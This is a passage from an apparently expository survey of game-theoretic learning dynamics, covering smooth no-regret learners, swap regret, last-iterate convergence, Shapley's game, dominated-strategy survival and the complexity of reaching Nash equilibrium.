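| Share of the run completed | $w_t$ | L pays | M pays |
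|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.205 | −0.217 |
| 25% | 0.378 | 0.082 | −0.094 |
| 43.5% | 0.295 | 0 | −0.012 |
| 50% | 0.269 | −0.026 | 0.014 |
| 75% | 0.182 | −0.113 | 0.101 |
| 100% | 0.119 | −0.176 | 0.164 |

L stops earning points after 43.5% of the run. By then it has earned an average of 0.043 per round over the whole horizon, or about 430 points if the horizon is 10,000 rounds. The frozen row player would keep its probability of U at 0.295 from then on. Its two half-sums would differ by $0.043\,T$, so it would clearly pass the smoothness test.

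The next table compares four ways in which the column player could act against the real row player.

| Column player's actions | Earns per round | Swap regret per round | Share of play on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| R throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L for 92.8% of the run, then R | 0 | 0.011 | 0.928 |
| L for 92.8% of the run, then M | 0.011 | 0 | 0.928 |
| L until 43.5%, R until 46.5%, then M | 0.092 | 0 | 0.435 |

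The last player always has the best action for the current round, so 0.092 per round is the most anyone could earn. L contributes about 0.043 of this and M about 0.049.

The player that always chooses R has no swap regret and earns no more than the best fixed action. But R just happens to suit this row player. Against the frozen row player, the same play would have a regret of 0.043 per round, so an algorithm that plays this way lacks the guarantee the theorem requires.

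The player that switches from L to M after 92.8% of the run switches as late as it can. By then L's total has fallen back to zero, and if the player kept playing L, replacing L with R would become profitable. Even this player earns 0.011 more per round than it would by playing any fixed action.

A player can outperform every fixed action and still do poorly compared with the equilibrium. If the row player always chose D, the column player could always choose M and earn 0.283 per round. The column player misses out on most of that because the row player adjusts slowly.

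### How large is the distance?

In this example, the proof guarantees a distance of $\beta^2$, or about 0.00015 per round. The other two standard rules give even smaller values when evaluated at the gaps used to show that they are smooth.

| Row player | $\bar w$ | $\beta$ | $\beta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 0.283 | 0.0122 | 0.00015 |
| Follow-the-perturbed-leader | 0.316 | 0.0097 | 0.00009 |
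| Projected gradient ascent, steps of $1/\sqrt t$ | 0.264 | 0.0087 | 0.00008 |

This bound is small for every smooth learner. The excess $A/T$ is greatest when $w_t$ equals 1 for half the run and 0 for the other half. That gives $A/T = 1/4$ and $\beta = 1/16$, so $\beta^2$ is at most 1/256, or about 0.004.

The guarantee is meaningful only once the column player's regret is smaller than these amounts. For the Blum–Mansour version of multiplicative weights, Hartline's general bound on swap regret in this game is about $8.9/\sqrt T$ per round, which stays above 0.00015 for more than three billion rounds.

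The bound is this small largely because the general proof has to cover every smooth learner. For multiplicative weights, the inequality $E \ge \beta f_L$ gives a better bound. The column player has to earn nearly everything L could have earned in the first 43.5% of the run, so it has to play L in nearly all of those rounds. Therefore $f_L$ is at least about 0.435, and the excess is at least about 0.0053 per round, about 36 times $\beta^2$. This is still small compared with the payoffs, which range from −0.72 to 0.70.

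The distance can be much larger in other games. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with two learners in a 3×3 game with payoffs between −1 and 1. Both used optimistic gradient descent, a version of gradient ascent that treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. After 1,000 rounds, they had averaged 0.479 and 0.503. The best fixed actions would have averaged 0.327 and 0.342, so the record was at least 0.16 away from every IVFE.

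At the game's only Nash equilibrium, the two players' payoffs add up to 0.583, but the learners' payoffs added up to 0.982, close to the maximum of 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a general result for a family of such learners in two-player games. If the learning rate is small enough, either the players' current strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium in some round, or both players beat every fixed action by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their result requires both players to use particular algorithms, whereas the theorem about $G_T$ covers any smooth learner and any opponent with the right guarantee.

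### A weaker assumption about the column player

The proof uses the absence of swap regret in two places, but the first, the argument about the frozen row player, needs only the absence of external regret. This is because that argument compares the column player's earnings with those from always playing L, a fixed action.

What happens if the column player has only that weaker guarantee? The following answer is an inference from the proof. Let $S$ be the column player's swap regret per round in $G_T$. Replacing L with R gains $-\ell$, so $\ell \ge -S$. Making that replacement and also replacing R with M gains $x-\ell$, so $x-\ell \le S$. Substituting both into the formula for $E$ gives

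$$E+2S \;\ge\; \beta f_L .$$

Because $f_L$ is still at least $3\beta$, either $E$ or $S$ must be at least $\beta^2$. In the first case the column player does better than any fixed action would have, and in the second the record does not satisfy the conditions for a correlated equilibrium. Either way, the record stays at least $\beta^2$ from every IVFE, and therefore away from every Nash equilibrium.

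So the negative result about Nash equilibrium also holds when both players use ordinary multiplicative weights. A column player using them would behave much like the one in the table that plays L for the first 92.8% of the run and then R, since L has the highest total until then. This player earns no more than the best fixed action, but its swap regret is 0.011 per round.

### Separate averages and single rounds

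The theorem concerns the record of play, which is a joint distribution. In $G_T$ this distribution is correlated because both players change their behavior over the run, so it cannot be an exact Nash equilibrium. The correlation does not rule out that the players' separate averages come closer to equilibrium, as they do in zero-sum games.

They do not, although Hartline and colleagues do not make this point and it has to be inferred from the construction. The row player's average strategy is to play U with probability $\bar w$. Against that strategy, M and R each earn 0 and L earns

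$$\bar w(1-\bar w-\beta)+(1-\bar w)(-\bar w-\beta) = -\beta .$$

If both players drew their actions independently from their average strategies, the column player would play L with probability $f_L$ and lose $\beta f_L$ per round, which it could avoid by switching to M or R. The pair of averages therefore violates the column player's equilibrium condition by exactly $\beta f_L$, which is at least $3\beta^2$ in general and at least about 0.0053 for multiplicative weights. The calculation requires only that the column player have no external regret.

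The strategies in a single round may nevertheless be close to a Nash equilibrium. When the column player earns 0.092 by always choosing the best action for the current round, the row player can never gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. The column player can't gain by deviating either, so the strategies in every round form an approximate Nash equilibrium, even though their average does not.

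Hartline and colleagues describe convergence of the last iterate as harder to achieve than convergence of the record, and if the players' strategies settle down, the record follows them. In $G_T$, the strategies do not settle within the horizon. They pass slowly through a long series of approximate equilibria, and a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium. With multiplicative weights, the row player starts by mixing U and D evenly while the column player chooses L, and ends by playing D about 88% of the time while the column player chooses M. The theorem is therefore an obstacle to reaching Nash equilibrium on average over time, but it does not prevent players from being close to equilibrium at each moment.

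### Why zero-sum games do not conflict with the theorem

In zero-sum games, smooth learners such as multiplicative weights do lead to Nash equilibria if each player's strategies are averaged separately over time. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, restate this result and note that small external regret does not guarantee the same in general games.

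The difference arises because the players' external regrets cannot have a negative sum in a zero-sum game, as Anagnostides and colleagues point out. A row player with no regret therefore cannot let the column player keep a constant excess.

In $G_T$ the row player's external regret is $\varepsilon\bar w$, which is about 0.006 per round in the example with 10,000 rounds and goes to zero as the horizon grows. The column player's external regret stays at or below $-3\beta^2$, so the sum of the two regrets is negative for large $T$. This is possible because the column player's gains do not reduce the row player's payoff. If they did, a row player with no regret would have to respond to them, and the column player could not rely on the same slow drift from U to D.

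Faster learning does not remove this difference. Soleymani and Piliouras designed a form of regret matching for games with any number of players. If all players use it, each player's total external regret stays below a fixed bound instead of growing with $\sqrt T$. The record then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria with an error proportional to $1/T$. In a zero-sum game, this makes the averages approach a Nash equilibrium faster. In a game like $G_T$, reducing the column player's regret faster only makes the inequality $E+2S\ge\beta f_L$ accurate sooner.

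### Two open questions

An earlier corollary by Hartline and colleagues shows that a player with no swap regret against every opponent cannot also guarantee nonnegative external regret on its own. But a guarantee against every opponent may be more than is needed, so they look for a weaker property that a player can secure alone and that makes the record converge to an IVFE whenever all players have it.

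A property might, for instance, limit the player's excess over the best fixed action only against opponents that have the same property. The theorem rules out as a solution any such property that a smooth learner with no swap regret could satisfy. If one copy of the learner plays the row role in $G_T$ and another plays the column role, both have the property, but the record still stays away from every IVFE.

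A requirement on external regret alone would not be enough. According to Guzmán and colleagues, Eyal Gofer and Yishay Mansour proved in 2016 that the lowest possible external regret of a family of learners is nonnegative. But such learners can still have large swap regret, as Hedge does in the two-state example.

Hartline and colleagues conjecture that no suitable property exists. The theorem leaves only non-smooth learners as a possibility, and some of these, such as AdaHedge and its no-swap-regret version, can have good guarantees. As the row player in $G_T$, such a learner would settle on D within a few rounds, and the column player would then learn to play M. Because (D, M) is the game's Nash equilibrium, proving the conjecture would require a different game.

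Their other open question is whether players could learn an IVFE if the learning did not have to be smooth but the number of rounds had to be polynomial in the size of the game. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, efficient learners cannot do this for Nash equilibria, because running them would be a fast way to compute an equilibrium. The same argument does not work for IVFEs, since linear programs already find them in polynomial time.

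The games $G_T$ do not settle this question either. They always have two rows and three columns, so if size means the number of actions, a polynomial limit on the horizon is a constant. If size also includes the digits needed to write the payoffs, the horizon still grows too fast for a polynomial limit. With the best learning rate for multiplicative weights, $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so each additional decimal digit in $\varepsilon$ makes the horizon 100 times longer.

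*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes a related obstacle. No known learning process both converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point and has steps that are easy to compute. A process that moves straight to a chosen Nash equilibrium always converges, but computing even one of its steps is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Someone who knew both players' payoffs could easily compute the corresponding step for an IVFE. An uncoupled learner knows only its own payoffs, so the question is whether players can make up for that missing knowledge in a reasonable number of rounds.

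## What does gradual adjustment do in a game that stays fixed?

The theorem about smooth learners uses a different game $G_T$ for each horizon $T$, with a payoff gap that shrinks as $T$ grows. If two players play one of these games for longer, the smooth learner has time to finish adjusting, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Standard learners never settle in some other fixed games, but slow adjustment to a small gap is not the cause.

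### One game over longer runs

In the game constructed earlier for multiplicative weights with 10,000 rounds and a learning rate of 0.01, the row player's payoff gap between U and D is $\varepsilon = 0.02$. If the payoffs stay the same and the learning rate is $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$ for a run of $T$ rounds, then on a long run the row player chooses U in about $(\ln 2)/(\eta\varepsilon)$ rounds. With a million rounds and $\eta = 0.001$, that is about 34,700 rounds, or 3.5% of the run.

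| Rounds $T$ | Share of rounds on U | Always playing M earns | Most the column player can earn above its best fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28.3% | 0 | 0.092 |
| 100,000 | 10.9% | 0.174 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5% | 0.248 | 0.009 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.280 | 0.0009 |

In the first row, L is the column player's best action for 43.5% of the run. In the third row, it is best for only 4.4% of the run, and a column player with no regret must play M in most of the remaining rounds. The record of play therefore approaches (D, M). This equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player would lose by deviating alone. The row player would lose 0.02 and the column player at least 0.283.

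The same is true of any single game in the sequence and any two learners with no external regret. As in the two-action test, the payoff gap between U and D is fixed, so a row player with no regret must play U a vanishing share of the time. The column player then faces D almost all the time and must settle on M.

In each of these games, the record of play is close to equilibrium once the horizon is long enough, but no single horizon is long enough for all of them. The theorem rules out a rate of convergence that holds for all games of a given size. With a learning rate of $1/\sqrt T$, multiplicative weights takes about 12 million rounds to bring U below 1% of play when the gap is 0.02, and about 1.2 billion when it is 0.002. For coarse correlated equilibria, by contrast, a single rate holds for all games of a given size and payoff range.

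### A zero-sum game with a slow last iterate

Similarly, in two-player zero-sum games, the last iterate (the players' current strategies) can converge in every game without converging at one rate for all games, even though the players' average strategies converge at a uniform rate.

When players use plain multiplicative weights in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all actions, their current strategies spiral outwards instead of converging. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest round's losses twice, as a forecast of the next round's, and this makes the current strategies converge to equilibrium. It also keeps regret low. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), each player's total regret grows only like $\log T$ when all players use it, even in games that are not zero-sum.

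Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) found, in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, that no single convergence rate holds for these strategies in every game. Their counterexample has one parameter, a small number $\delta$. Each cell shows what player $x$ loses and player $y$ gains.

| | $y$ plays 1 | $y$ plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ plays 1 | $\tfrac12+\delta$ | $\tfrac12$ |
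| $x$ plays 2 | $0$ | $1$ |

In the only Nash equilibrium, $x$ plays action 1 with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, which is almost 1, and $y$ plays action 1 with probability $1/(2+2\delta)$, just under one half. Cai and colleagues measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by best-responding to the other's current strategy.

If $x_1$ is the probability that $x$ plays action 1, then action 1 earns $y$ this much more than action 2:

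$$(1+\delta)\,x_1 - 1 .$$

The difference lies between $-1$ and $\delta$, so in a single round action 1 can fall behind by as much as one point but can catch up by at most $\delta$.

Both players start with an even mix, and play then goes through three stages:

1. Action 1 is the worse action for $y$, so $y$ moves away from it. This makes action 1 better for $x$, and $x$ moves towards it until it passes the equilibrium probability $1/(1+\delta)$.
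2. Now action 1 is the better action for $y$, but by at most $\delta$ per round. It takes $y$ a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$ to return to its equilibrium probability. During all of this time action 1 is also better for $x$, by a sizable amount, so its lead in $x$'s running totals grows in proportion to $1/\delta$.
3. Once $y$ passes its equilibrium probability, action 2 becomes better for $x$. But $x$ chooses by its totals, and action 2 needs another $1/\delta$ rounds or so to make up the deficit. Meanwhile $x$ still plays action 1 almost all the time, so $y$ keeps moving past its equilibrium probability.

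Cai and colleagues prove that, for any small enough $\delta$ and step size, the duality gap is at least a fixed constant in some round after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, no bound on the gap that depends only on the horizon and the number of actions can go to zero.

In a rough calculation for small step sizes, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, player $y$'s probability of action 1 first falls to about 0.08, then takes around 2,400 rounds to climb back to its equilibrium value. By then, $x$ plays action 2 with probability less than $e^{-60}$. The duality gap is only about 0.005 at that point, but after another 2,400 rounds or so, $y$ plays action 1 with probability 0.92 and the gap is about 0.43. With $\delta = 0.001$, all this takes about ten times as long. Play then repeats the loop on a slightly smaller scale, and for any fixed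 $\delta$ the loops eventually shrink to the equilibrium.

The players' average strategies are much closer to equilibrium. After those 5,000 rounds, their duality gap is on the order of 0.003, because $y$'s long spells below and above one half cancel out. Tsuchiya (2026) states in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* that when the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the average strategies under optimistic multiplicative weights approach equilibrium with an error proportional to $\log(mn)/T$. He proves that no deterministic learning rule can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when $m = n$.

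#### Later work on the same rule

Cai and colleagues left open whether at least one round in a run must come close to equilibrium. A follow-up, *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025), proved that in 2×2 zero-sum games, at least one of $T$ rounds has a duality gap of order $T^{-1/6}$ at most, whatever the payoffs. Picking a round at random does not work as well. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) reports that the follow-up also proved lower bounds for both a random round and the last one.

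Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, improved the rate for the best round to about $T^{-1/2}$. They also showed that in some games, every round of a finite run stays far from equilibrium if distance is measured by the players' probabilities instead of their possible gains. This can happen because strategies with quite different probabilities may have nearly equal payoffs.

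They explain the slowness with an energy function of the players' running totals. Each round of the optimistic rule lowers this energy, and lower energy means strategies closer to equilibrium. But when a strategy puts almost all its probability on one action, the energy function is nearly flat in the direction of movement, so a round barely lowers it. If the equilibrium gives some action a small probability $\delta$, play spends many rounds in these flat regions. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the distance to equilibrium then shrinks roughly like $\exp(-e^{-1/\delta}\,T)$, and that this dependence on $\delta$ cannot be improved. The number of rounds needed can therefore grow exponentially in $1/\delta$.

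### Smoothness and forgetting are different properties

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent does much better in the last iterate. Its duality gap in round $T$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, with a constant that depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. In the game above, it also moves $x$ to action 1 and then brings $y$ slowly back. But once $x$'s probability of action 1 reaches 1, the projection discards any further push. When $y$ passes its equilibrium probability, $x$ has no accumulated push to undo, so it starts to leave the boundary almost at once.

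Gradient ascent is a smooth learner. In the two-action test with a constant step size $\eta$ and a gap of $1/(\eta T)$, it lowers the worse action's probability linearly from 0.5 to 0 over the run. The optimistic version takes one extra step at the start and is otherwise the same, because a forecast based on the last round is exact when payoffs never change. A smooth learner can therefore have a uniform last-iterate rate in zero-sum games and still, as the row player in $G_T$, keep the record away from equilibrium.

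Regret matching is not smooth, because it drops the worse action after one round of the test, but it carries its regret totals forward indefinitely. A variant called regret matching plus resets every negative total to zero, which discards part of the history.

| | Keeps full totals | Forgets old payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Multiplicative weights | Projected gradient ascent |
| Not smooth | Regret matching | Regret matching plus |

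Cai and colleagues prove their lower bound for optimistic rules that choose a strategy using total past losses plus a regularizer, a penalty that keeps the strategy from jumping to an extreme. The bound covers four common regularizers, including the squared Euclidean norm. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent uses that norm too, but the important difference is that it applies the regularizer only to the latest step, while the rules covered by the bound apply it to the whole history. They do not prove the bound for regret matching, but they note that regret matching plus performs far better than regret matching in solvers for large games such as poker, although the two have similar regret guarantees.

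They also conjecture that a decreasing learning rate would not help, because it slows the players down. In their simulations with an adaptive rate, the loops were smaller but each took more rounds. AdaHedge keeps full totals and never raises its learning rate, so its quick reaction in the two-action test is no reason to expect its last iterate to converge quickly here.

### A 3×3 game in which even the averages fail

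Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues (2010), in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, proved that multiplicative weights can fail to converge even when the game stays fixed, and that averaging over time does not fix this. In the fixed games discussed so far, convergence was slow but certain. Their game comes from Lloyd Shapley, who used it to show that fictitious play does not always converge. In fictitious play, which is the same as follow-the-leader, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. The row player's payoff comes first.

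| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players get a payoff of 0 when their actions match. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses every action with equal probability and has an expected payoff of 1. The players could average 1.5 each by avoiding matches, but for every pair of actions, at least one of them would prefer to switch.

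Both players use multiplicative weights with fixed learning rates and see the expected payoffs of all their actions. If they start with identical distributions and moderate, equal learning rates, they converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast. Any mismatch at the start leads away from it. With equal rates, and with $p_i$ and $q_i$ for the row and column players' current probabilities, Daskalakis and colleagues track

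$$\Phi = \max_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \min_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. They show that $\Phi$ rises in every round and has no upper limit. Eventually one player puts more than 99.9% of its probability on an action that the other plays less than 0.1% of the time.

From then on the players use nearly pure strategies and take turns switching. Play cycles through the six cells off the diagonal in the order (1,2), (3,2), (3,1), (2,1), (2,3), (1,3). Each stay in a cell is at least 1.8 times as long as the one before, so the latest stay always makes up a sizable share of all the rounds so far, and the averages never settle.

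An idealised version, in which each player always uses the action with the highest total, explains the growth. Follow the column player's action 1 from the moment the player abandons it for action 3. While play is in (2,3) and then (1,3), action 1 falls behind the leading action by 1 point per round. In (1,2) it falls behind by 2 points per round. Only in (3,2) does it catch up, by 1 point per round. If $s_k$ is the length of the $k$-th stay, then

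$$s_k = 2s_{k-1}+s_{k-2}+s_{k-3} .$$

In the long run, each stay lasts about 2.55 times as long as the last and, by the time it ends, makes up 61% of all rounds played. A given action's share of a player's past rounds swings between about 2% and 85%, compared with an equilibrium share of one third.

Cycling and memory together cause this failure. The longer a player stays with one action, the larger the deficit that the other actions must make up. The failure requires neither a shrinking gap nor a smooth learner, since follow-the-leader goes through the same cycle. Changing the learning rate alters when each player switches, but not the proportions in which the stays grow.

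The record also fails in a different way from the record in $G_T$, where a column player with no swap regret earned too much for an IVFE. In the idealised cycle, each player earns exactly as much as its best fixed action would have, so the record meets that condition, but it is not close to a correlated equilibrium. Each player's swap regret keeps moving between about 0.03 and 0.15 per round. For example, when the row player is about to abandon action 3, it would have earned more by playing action 2 in every round in which it had played 3. The example therefore does not apply directly to players with no swap regret, who would have to leave this path.

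Daskalakis and colleagues prove similar results when players see only the payoffs against the opponent's actual move, or only the payoff they received. In those settings, random draws make the players' distributions differ, so starting with identical ones no longer protects them.

### When players see only each other's moves

Random draws can also prevent the last iterate from converging in much simpler games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they do not. The only equilibrium is for both to mix evenly. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) covers all 2×2 games that, like this one, have a fully mixed equilibrium and no other. The players see their opponent's moves but not the probabilities behind them.

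They make three assumptions about each player's rule:

- Its total external regret is at most of order $\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds against any opponent, which is the best possible order.
- Its strategy depends only on the round number and the opponent's average action so far. They call this mean-based, in a different sense from Braverman and colleagues.
- In any given round, its strategy moves in one direction only as that average rises.

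Under these assumptions, the players' current strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability one.

Suppose a learner must keep its regret low, and its opponent plays its equilibrium mix for a long time, then plays heads in every one of the last $\alpha\sqrt t$ rounds. During the first part, all of the learner's strategies have the same expected payoff, so it cannot make expected gains to offset later losses. In the last part, if the learner stays near its equilibrium mix, it loses a constant amount per round compared with always playing the best response to heads. If $\alpha$ is large enough, this loss exceeds the permitted regret. The learner must therefore change its strategy by a constant amount when the opponent's count of heads shifts by order $\sqrt t$.

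But a count of fair coin tosses shifts by that much through chance alone, so even an opponent who stays at equilibrium will keep setting off this response. Suppose the learner plays matching pennies against such an opponent, using multiplicative weights with a learning rate of $1/\sqrt t$. After a million rounds, the standard deviation of the opponent's count of heads is 500. The difference between the totals of the learner's two actions then has a standard deviation of 2,000, and multiplying by the learning rate of 0.001 gives an exponent with a standard deviation of 2. The learner's probability of heads is therefore outside the range from 0.12 to 0.88 about a third of the time. If the learner saw the opponent's probabilities instead of its actions, the two totals would always be equal and the learner would stay at one half.

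For the case where both players learn, Muthukumar and colleagues argue by contradiction. If one player's strategy converged to its equilibrium mix, that player's moves would be random enough to keep the other player's strategy from converging.

Randomness causes the swings here, and slower adjustment would reduce them. A learning rate of $t^{-2/3}$ is 0.0001 after a million rounds, and against the same opponent the learner's probability of heads would stay between 0.45 and 0.55 about two-thirds of the time. The swings would shrink toward zero as play continued. However, slower adjustment weakens the regret guarantee. With fixed rates of these sizes over a million rounds, the standard bound on total regret rises from about 1,200 to about 7,000. The theorem does not apply to such a learner, because its regret is no longer of the best possible order.

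Muthukumar and colleagues extend the result to optimistic rules and to some with adaptive learning rates, so optimistic multiplicative weights loses its last-iterate convergence in these games when players observe only moves. Its average strategies still converge in zero-sum games like matching pennies, because that requires only low regret. The theorem about $G_T$ depends little on what the players observe. Hartline and colleagues assume that each learner sees expected payoffs, but note that standard arguments about averages of random draws remove the assumption.

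### A dominated strategy that survives

In $G_T$, D is always better than U, and the row player keeps using U only because the run ends too soon. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, showed that under many learning rules a dominated strategy can survive forever, even when the payoff gap stays fixed.

The setting is a large population in which each agent uses one pure strategy and occasionally reconsiders it. A differential equation describes how the share $x_i$ of agents using each strategy $i$ changes. In the Smith dynamic, for example, an agent switches to a strategy with a higher payoff at a rate proportional to the difference.

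The construction starts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. Under the Smith dynamic, the population cycles around the equilibrium without settling. Hofbauer and Sandholm then add a fourth strategy, an exact twin of scissors. The population still cycles, and the shares using scissors and the twin become equal. Finally, they lower the twin's payoff by a small amount $d$, whatever the others play. Scissors now strictly dominates this "feeble twin", but because the dynamic is continuous in the payoffs, a small enough $d$ changes the cycle only slightly. From most starting points, the share of the population using the feeble twin exceeds one sixth infinitely often.

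The twin survives because rock and paper keep performing badly in turn. Whenever scissors does well, so does the twin, and agents leaving worse strategies move to both. The difference $d$ makes some agents move from the twin to scissors, but this flow is small compared with the inflow to the twin in each cycle. If the population settled, payoffs would stop changing and the dominated twin would die out. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore describe survival as a disequilibrium phenomenon.

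Their main theorem replaces the Smith dynamic with any rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The motion changes continuously with payoffs and with the state of the population.
- Growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated whenever the population is moving.
- The population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria.
- An unused strategy that is a best response starts to grow.

Continuity, like smoothness, means that a tiny payoff gap has only a gradual effect. But continuity alone isn't enough for the twin to survive. The replicator dynamic, $\dot x_i = x_i(F_i-\bar F)$, where $F_i$ is the payoff of strategy $i$ and $\bar F$ is the population average, is the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights. Under it, the ratio of the twin's share to that of scissors shrinks like $e^{-dt}$, where $d$ is the payoff gap between them, however much the population cycles. It violates the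 fourth condition, because a strategy that nobody uses can never grow.

Hofbauer and Sandholm regard this exception as fragile. If agents usually imitate others but occasionally choose a strategy directly by its payoff, all four conditions can hold and dominated strategies can survive. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) attribute this survival to rules that favor rare strategies, and show that some purely imitative rules also favor them.

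A small calculation shows the same contrast between individual learners. Suppose action A's payoff alternates between 1 for 500 rounds and 0 for the next 500. Action B's payoff is 0 when A's is 1, and 1 when A's is 0. Action C's payoff is always 0.01 lower than B's. Projected gradient ascent with a constant step size of 0.01 stops playing both B and C each time A's payoff is 1. When A's payoff drops to 0, the algorithm starts playing B and C again at the same time, because the projection has erased any record of how far C had fallen behind. It plays C in about 24% of all rounds for as long as the pattern lasts.

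Multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.01 accumulates C's deficit relative to B, which grows by 0.01 every round. After 100,000 rounds, C's probability is less than one ten-thousandth of B's. Both rules are smooth and respond slowly to a gap of 0.01, but only multiplicative weights adds up that gap from one cycle to the next. The same long memory delays the convergence of its last iterate in the zero-sum game of Cai and colleagues.

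## Which learning rules do reach Nash equilibrium, and at what cost?

Some uncoupled learning rules use random search to reach a Nash equilibrium in almost every finite game. Each player holds one strategy for a while, tests it, and draws a new one if the test fails. The search can take an extremely long time. Gradual rules such as multiplicative weights can reach equilibrium much faster, but only in certain games or from nearby starting points.

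### Barriers to convergence in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who adjust their strategies continuously. If $x$ lists all the players' current strategies and $u^i$ is player $i$'s payoff function, then player $i$'s strategy moves according to

$$\dot x^i = F^i(x;\, u^i).$$

The process is deterministic, and it is uncoupled because $F^i$ does not contain the other players' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell consider families of games with only one Nash equilibrium each. They require $F$ to have continuous derivatives in $x$, and small deviations from equilibrium to die out exponentially, which means that every eigenvalue of the matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium has a negative real part. Without assuming anything about whether players try to raise their payoffs, they prove that no such process converges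 to equilibrium in every game.

One proof uses a three-player game devised by James Jordan. Each player chooses action 1 or 2. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Each player gets a payoff of 1 for differing and 0 for matching. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

1. Raise player 3's payoff from a mismatch to 1.1 when player 3 plays action 1. Player 3 is now indifferent between the two actions only if player 1 plays action 1 with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. In the new equilibrium player 1 does so, and the other two still mix evenly.
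2. A process that converges in the new game must stay still at its equilibrium. Player 1 therefore does not move from 0.524 while the others mix evenly.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so player 1 does not move from that point in the original game either. The same holds for every other probability close to 1/2.
4. In the original game, then, player 1's own deviation from 1/2 does nothing to bring player 1 back. The corresponding diagonal entry in the matrix of derivatives is zero, and so are the entries for players 2 and 3. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so they can't all have negative real parts.

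A player's equilibrium mix depends on what makes someone else indifferent, and an uncoupled player does not know the other player's payoffs.

The condition on derivatives is smoothness in the usual mathematical sense, which differs from being a smooth learner. A process that is differentiable in the strategies is not a smooth learner if it is also scale-invariant, because it then leaves a slightly worse action at the same speed however small the payoff gap is. Projected gradient ascent is a smooth learner, but its motion has a kink where a probability reaches zero.

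The state $x$ can also be the average of past play, as in continuous versions of fictitious play, so the result also applies to some time averages. Hartline and colleagues report that Toonsi and Shamma extended the result in 2023 to processes with additional memory.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), the preprint of a 2023 article by Milionis and colleagues, proves another result, which does not assume uncoupledness. It considers deterministic rules that compute the players' next strategies continuously from their current ones, even with full knowledge of the game. In some games, no such rule makes the Nash equilibria exactly the states to which play can keep returning when arbitrarily small errors disturb it. In one of these games, the equilibria form a closed loop but the space of all strategy pairs has no hole, so no continuous rule can draw the whole space stably onto the loop.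 The result does not apply to a rule that heads for one chosen equilibrium, because that rule does not come to rest at the others.

Random moves avoid both of these obstacles, but they do not always help players who observe very little. Yakov Babichenko's *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (2012) shows that when players have finite memory and see only their own actions and payoffs, no single learning rule works in almost all games that have a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. A rule works if the share of rounds that the players spend at a pure equilibrium goes to 1. Under the same limits, rules can still lead to approximate equilibria.

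### Computation and communication

Even a rule that always converges may take too long. In the mid-2000s, two groups led by Constantinos Daskalakis and Xi Chen proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, and Chen's group proved this for two-player games. A problem in this class always has a solution, because a path through a very large graph must end somewhere, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in PPAD. If so, no efficiently computable learning rule can reach equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds in every two-player game. This limit applies to both coupled and uncoupled rules, but it doesn't rule out convergence after exponentially many rounds.

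*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* makes the stronger conjecture that if every game has a process that converges to Nash equilibrium and whose individual steps are easy to compute, then every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. If this is true, the difficulty would lie in computing individual steps as well as in the total time.

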